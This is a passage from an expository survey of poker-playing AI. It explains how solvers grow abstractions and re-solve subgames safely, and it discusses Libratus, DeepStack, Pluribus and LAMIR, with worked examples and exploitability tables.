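Suppose the abstraction of the game with two rows and four columns starts with only column c. The row player soon always chooses A, and the column player loses 8 each time. The column player would have lost nothing with column d, so d's regret grows by 8 per iteration. Once the solver adds d, the abstract game has the same equilibrium as the full game, in which the row player picks B with probability 8/9. Against that strategy, the column player loses more with a or b than with c or d, so the solver doesn't have to add them.

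The solver can add an action without restarting. It treats the action as if it had always been available but never chosen, which leaves the regrets in the rest of the game correct. It then has to fill in how the opponent would have replied, and it works out sensible replies in a small auxiliary game because random ones would make the new action look far too good. If the new action's regret is still above CFR's usual limit, the solver gives all $T$ earlier iterations a lower weight $w$. After $T'$ more iterations, CFR's usual bound for two-player zero-sum games still holds, with $wT+T'$ in place of the total number of iterations.

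The solver eventually adds to the abstraction any missing action whose regret keeps growing in proportion to $T$. The strategy therefore converges to an equilibrium of the full game, even if players have infinitely many actions. Adding an action can temporarily make the strategy more exploitable, but the solver then adds the actions that exploit it.

Brown and Sandholm tested this on a version of Leduc hold'em in which players can bet any amount from 1% to 100% of the pot. They measured exploitability in the full game, using the pseudo-harmonic mapping for bets missing from the abstraction. Fixed abstractions with two, three and five bet sizes stopped improving after a while, but the growing abstraction kept improving. With a slightly stricter rule for adding actions, the growing abstraction was less exploitable than all three fixed ones throughout the run.

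The finished strategy still has to fit in memory, and no-limit hold'em has far too many possible bets for a solver to add every one an opponent might find useful. A program that computes during play needs the detail for only one hand at a time.

### Solving the part that play has reached

In *subgame solving*, a program begins with a coarse strategy for the whole game, called the *blueprint*. When play reaches a certain point, the program builds a more detailed model of the rest of the game, called a *subgame*. The subgame starts from the real pot, includes every hand that either player might hold given the public cards and the betting, and can include more bet sizes and finer groups of hands than the blueprint. The program solves the subgame and takes its next action from the solution.

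In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) applied this to the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. Their program uses the blueprint and Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each player is to hold each hand, then solves the rest of the game. This also corrects any error in the pot size left over from translating earlier bets.

On hands that reached the last round, the new method improved the program's results by 87 ± 50 mbb/g against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 against Slumbot, the two strongest programs from the 2013 competition. It took about eight seconds per hand.

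But Ganzfried and Sandholm also proved that the method can fail badly, even with perfect inputs. In their example, player 1 chooses rock, paper or scissors, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice. The subgame is player 2's decision. The blueprint has player 1 choose each option a third of the time, which is optimal. Every reply then earns player 2 zero on average, so "always rock" is an exact solution of the subgame, even though player 1 can beat it every time by playing paper.

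More computation would not help, because the blueprint and the subgame solution are both exact. The solver treats player 1's earlier choice as fixed, but player 1 can change it after learning how player 2 solves the subgame. The single-agent test in the two-state game failed for the same reason. Ganzfried and Sandholm show that the danger is smaller if the opponent can punish any bad solution by changing only their play within the subgame. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet this condition, because player 1 has no moves in the subgame.

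### Coin Toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to show what information a subgame solver needs. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns \$0.50 on average if it is heads and loses \$0.50 if it is tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses \$1 if the guess is right and wins \$1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which costs as much as a wrong guess.

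If player 2 guesses heads with probability $p$ and never forfeits, playing on earns player 1 an average of $1-2p$ with heads and $2p-1$ with tails. At $p=1/4$ these are \$0.50 and −\$0.50, the same amounts that selling earns. Player 1 then averages zero, which is the value of the game.

If the two selling prices were swapped, the best $p$ would be 3/4, even though the game after the decision to play on would be the same. The best $p$ therefore depends on a part of the game that play has not reached, and a solver that uses only the guessing subgame can't find it.

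Now suppose player 2's blueprint is poor. It guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. In the same blueprint, player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. *Unsafe* subgame solving, the kind Ganzfried and Sandholm used, assumes that player 1 followed the blueprint. The probability of heads after player 1 plays on is then

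$$\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2}=\frac35$$

so the solver tells player 2 always to guess heads. Player 1 can respond by selling with heads and playing on with tails, which earns an average of \$0.75. A best response to the blueprint earns only \$0.50, so the new solution is worse than the strategy it replaced.

### Making the solution safe

*Safe* subgame solving lets the opponent decline to enter the subgame. The solver works on an auxiliary game in which player 1 sees the coin and then either enters the subgame or takes a fixed payoff. The payoff is \$0 with heads and \$0.50 with tails, which is what player 1 could already earn by playing on against the blueprint.

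Player 2 can hold player 1 to those amounts by keeping the old strategy, so an equilibrium of the auxiliary game never gives player 1 more, whichever way the coin landed. Player 2's strategy outside the subgame doesn't change. A best response to the new strategy therefore can't earn more than a best response to the blueprint.

If player 2 never forfeits, this requires $1-2p\le0$ and $2p-1\le\tfrac12$, so $p$ must be between 1/2 and 3/4. The basic method, *resolving*, accepts any solution that meets the limits, including the blueprint with its pointless forfeits. A stricter method, *maxmargin*, maximizes the smaller of the two improvements over the blueprint, which gives $p=5/8$.

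These limits are stricter than necessary. A player 1 who sees heads could have sold the coin for \$0.50, so playing on for \$0 was a mistake. Player 2 can let the payoff for heads rise to \$0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to play on, and can so defend better against tails. Brown and Sandholm call this *reach* subgame solving. Adding it to maxmargin gives $p=1/2$.

| Player 2's strategy | Chance of guessing heads | Player 1's payoff for playing on with heads | Player 1's payoff for playing on with tails | Exploitability |
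|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

A program that solves whichever subgame comes up is in effect solving all of them, so any allowance for the opponent's mistakes must be shared among the subgames. Suppose playing on leads by chance to one of two identical guessing subgames, and player 1 earns \$0 with heads in both. The payoff can safely rise to \$1 in one of them, because player 1 gets there only half the time. If both payoffs rose to \$1, playing on would be worth \$1, twice as much as selling. Brown and Sandholm avoid this by letting each payoff rise by only \$0.50.

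The alternative payoffs in the table come from a poor blueprint, so they still don't lead to the optimal strategy. If they were \$0.50 for heads and −\$0.50 for tails, the amounts player 1 earns against optimal play, only $p=1/4$ would satisfy both limits. A program can't know these amounts exactly, but it can estimate them. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the true amount, maxmargin produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest achievable by changing the subgames.

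A coarse abstraction can estimate the value of a game well even if the strategy it produces is exploitable. In a two-round form of no-limit hold'em, the first player loses about 37 mbb/g under perfect play. An abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size gave an estimate of 35 mbb/g for this loss, although the strategy it produced for the first player could lose 112 mbb/g. A new strategy computed from such estimates may, in principle, be more exploitable than the blueprint.

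Brown and Sandholm measured these methods in the two-round game. The blueprint grouped flop hands into buckets, and subgame solving then kept every hand separate. The table gives exploitability in mbb/g. The method in the last row uses estimated payoffs, accounts for their uncertainty, and allows for the opponent's earlier mistakes.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
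| Blueprint only | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Estimated payoffs with reach | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

With 2,000 buckets, unsafe solving did about as well as the best method, but with 30,000 it made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. A designer who can't measure exploitability in the full game can't tell which result to expect.

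The choice among equilibria matters here too, because in Coin Toss the blueprint is itself a solution of the basic auxiliary game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm's 2026 refinement addresses this kind of problem.

### Including the opponent's real bet

A program can also solve a subgame whenever the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint lacks. The new subgame begins after the real bet, so the program doesn't have to translate it. The alternative payoff for each hand is an estimate of the most the opponent could have earned with it by staying inside the abstraction. The solver then searches for a reply that makes the new bet no more profitable than the bets in the blueprint. If the opponent later makes another bet that the blueprint lacks, the program solves a new subgame. Brown and Sandholm call this *nested subgame solving*.

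The test used a two-round game with bets of 50%, 75% and 100% of the pot. One player's abstraction lacked the 75% bet, while the opponent could use all three. Neither player grouped cards, so the results measure only the effect of the missing bet.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability, mbb/g |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | 1,465 |
| Nested resolving | 150 |
| Nested unsafe solving | 148 |
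| Nested maxmargin | 122 |
| Nested maxmargin with reach | 119 |

Leaving out a single bet size made the program that used translation almost twice as exploitable as one that folds every hand, even though it included both a smaller and a larger size. Nested solving removed about 92% of that exploitability, leaving 119 mbb/g. Some of the remainder may come from the subgames themselves, because they also left out later bets of 75% of the pot.

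### Libratus and DeepStack

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, which uses nested solving in the full no-limit game. Its blueprint keeps all hands separate in the first two rounds and groups them in the last two, with 1.25 million buckets for the 2.4 billion possibilities in the final round. From the third round on, Libratus uses the blueprint only to estimate alternative payoffs, and it chooses its play by solving new subgames without grouping any hands. It also changes its bet sizes from one hand to the next, so opponents have to keep adapting.

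In most situations in the first two rounds, the remaining game is too large to solve during play, so Libratus still translates unusual bets to nearby sizes. Its blueprint includes many bet sizes for these rounds to keep the errors small.

Libratus also filled remaining gaps in its blueprint during a match. It recorded the first-round bet sizes its opponents used most and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. Each night it selected several of these bets and computed replies to them, and by morning it could add the replies that were close enough to an equilibrium. Its opponents' attempts to find weaknesses therefore helped determine where it added detail. The additions were mostly equilibrium strategies, so they also helped against other opponents.

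In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the heads-up game and won by 147 mbb/g, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. Two of them, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had been on the team that beat Claudico.

Libratus also played against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition. With only its blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/g. With nested solving, it won by 59 ± 28 when it used only bet sizes from its opponent's abstraction, and by 63 ± 28 without that restriction. These matches don't show how much protection nested solving gives, because Baby Tartanian8 was not trying to find bets that Libratus would misread. Brown and Sandholm report the exploitability of Libratus's methods only in smaller games.

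DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) has no stored strategy for the whole game. It solves a new subgame every time it has to act, which is called *continual re-solving*. Between decisions it keeps only two lists. The first gives the probability that DeepStack would have reached this point with each of its possible hands. The second gives a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each of the opponent's possible hands.

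DeepStack updates both lists from its latest solution when it acts, and adjusts them for each new public card. It doesn't need to change either list when the opponent bets. The next subgame starts from the real pot, so DeepStack never has to translate the bet.

Solving to the end of the game from the first round would take far too long. In the first two rounds, DeepStack therefore looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth after that. A hand's value depends partly on what the players are likely to hold, so the network's inputs include the probability of each player holding each hand, as well as the cards and the pot. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 10 million random situations from the third round and 1 million from the second.

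DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 ± 220 mbb/g, or 486 ± 40 after a correction for luck. Eleven professionals completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The field was weaker than the one Libratus faced. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals did not specialize in the heads-up game, and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat earlier leading programs.

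The test with Local Best Response (LBR) gives better evidence about exploitability. LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings, by 383 to 775 mbb/g. It lost the most when it used 56 bet sizes, the same setting in which it had won 2,403 mbb/g from the older program with no card abstraction. Both programs considered only a few bet sizes. When LBR bet a different size, the older program had to translate the bet, while DeepStack solved a new subgame. This suggests that translation caused much of the older program's loss. LBR can still miss weaknesses that take more planning to exploit.

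### Six players

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, applies similar ideas to six-player no-limit hold'em. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, it looks a few moves ahead and then lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others lean toward folding, calling or raising. Without this choice, the search would treat the opponents' later play as fixed, much as the solver in the rock-paper-scissors example treated player 1's choice as fixed.

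Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won 48 milli-big-blinds per game, as Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reported in 2019. This shows the method works well against strong players, but is weak evidence about its worst case, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect against five opponents who coordinate.

### The abstraction that remains

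DeepStack's search considers folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bets. Moravčík and colleagues prove that with every legal action in the search, its exploitability is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the network's values, $T$ is the number of CFR iterations, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. They acknowledge that leaving out bets voids this guarantee.

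If the abstraction omits one of the opponent's bets, the program can now reply sensibly once the opponent makes that bet. Until then, its search leaves the bet out, so the program may overestimate the value of an earlier action that exposes it to the bet.

Moravčík and colleagues used 100 random situations from the last round to measure how bet sizes affect the values the search computes. For comparison, they solved each situation with nine bet sizes and four times as many iterations.

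| Bets in the search, besides folding and calling | Information sets and actions to solve | Total error in the values, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| Pot, all-in | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| All nine sizes | 555,000 | 18.1 |

Adding a half-pot bet to the smallest set doubled the work and increased the error. This shows that finer detail can still give worse results inside a search, although it does not measure exploitability. LBR lost to DeepStack with each of three sets of bets that DeepStack could consider for its next action, and the margins of error were too large to tell which set was best.

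DeepStack's neural networks also use a card abstraction. Their input groups the players' possible hands into 1,000 buckets and gives a probability for each bucket, so some differences between hands are lost. This affects DeepStack's estimates of later rounds, but it can still play two hands from the same bucket differently because it considers every hand separately when making its current decision.

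### Learning which situations to group

In some games, even the part that play has reached is too large to search. Goofspiel is a game of bidding cards for prizes. In one version, players don't see each other's bids, so a player may have to consider a vast number of possible histories. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, which uses experience of playing the game to learn a small abstraction for the search.

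LAMIR trains neural networks to predict the results of actions and to group the information sets that fit what both players have seen. The designer sets the maximum number of groups, $L$, for each player, and chooses what to compare when grouping information sets. Kubíček and Lisý tried comparing legal actions, the strategy of a network trained by self-play, and the player's past actions. During play, LAMIR uses the predictions to build a small subgame and solves it with CFR+, without access to the rules.

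In five-card Goofspiel and a small version of Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, LAMIR had lower exact exploitability than the self-play network trained alongside it when it used enough groups. The largest set of possibilities in Oshi-Zumo has 625 information sets, but grouping them by legal actions into as few as five groups captured everything that mattered. In Goofspiel, LAMIR could separate all 30 information sets in the largest set but was still exploitable, mainly because of errors in the rewards it predicted. Learning an abstraction therefore adds a source of error that a program with the exact rules doesn't have.

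In larger games, Kubíček and Lisý could test LAMIR only in matches. The table gives its win rate against separately trained self-play networks, with at most 20 groups.

| Grouping based on | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| Self-play strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Search with a learned abstraction won more often than it lost in every case, but neither way of grouping was always better. Beating a network that doesn't search is also weak evidence of how much a best response could win. LAMIR does not yet apply to poker, because its model leaves out chance events such as dealing cards. It also keeps every legal action. Its groups can make a player forget earlier information, and CFR then loses its guarantee in many games.

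### Time during play

A program with a stored strategy can find its next action almost at once. Adding detail during play takes more time and computation, but not much considering that it avoids losses as large as those the older programs suffered against LBR. DeepStack averaged 3 seconds per action on a single graphics card, compared with 15 seconds for the professionals, some of whom were playing several games at once. Pluribus needed only two processors and 128 gigabytes of memory during play.

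Much of the computation still happens in advance. Producing the training examples for DeepStack's third-round network took more than 175 core-years, about a fifth of the computing time needed to solve limit hold'em.

More detail also quickly becomes expensive during play. If each player has at most $|A|$ actions and LAMIR looks $D$ moves ahead, its subgame can contain up to

$$\sum_{d=0}^{D}L^2|A|^{2d}$$

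positions. Doubling the number of groups can therefore quadruple the work, and looking one move further can multiply it by about $|A|^2$. With ten actions each, the extra move costs as much as ten times the number of groups. A designer with a few seconds per decision still has to choose between telling more situations apart, considering more actions and looking further ahead.

Searching during play also makes exploitability harder to measure. An evaluator can look up a stored strategy, but has to rerun the search to find out what a program like DeepStack would do in each situation. In one set of LBR tests, this computation limited Moravčík and colleagues to 10,000 hands per version of DeepStack, which left margins of error of more than 200 mbb/g.
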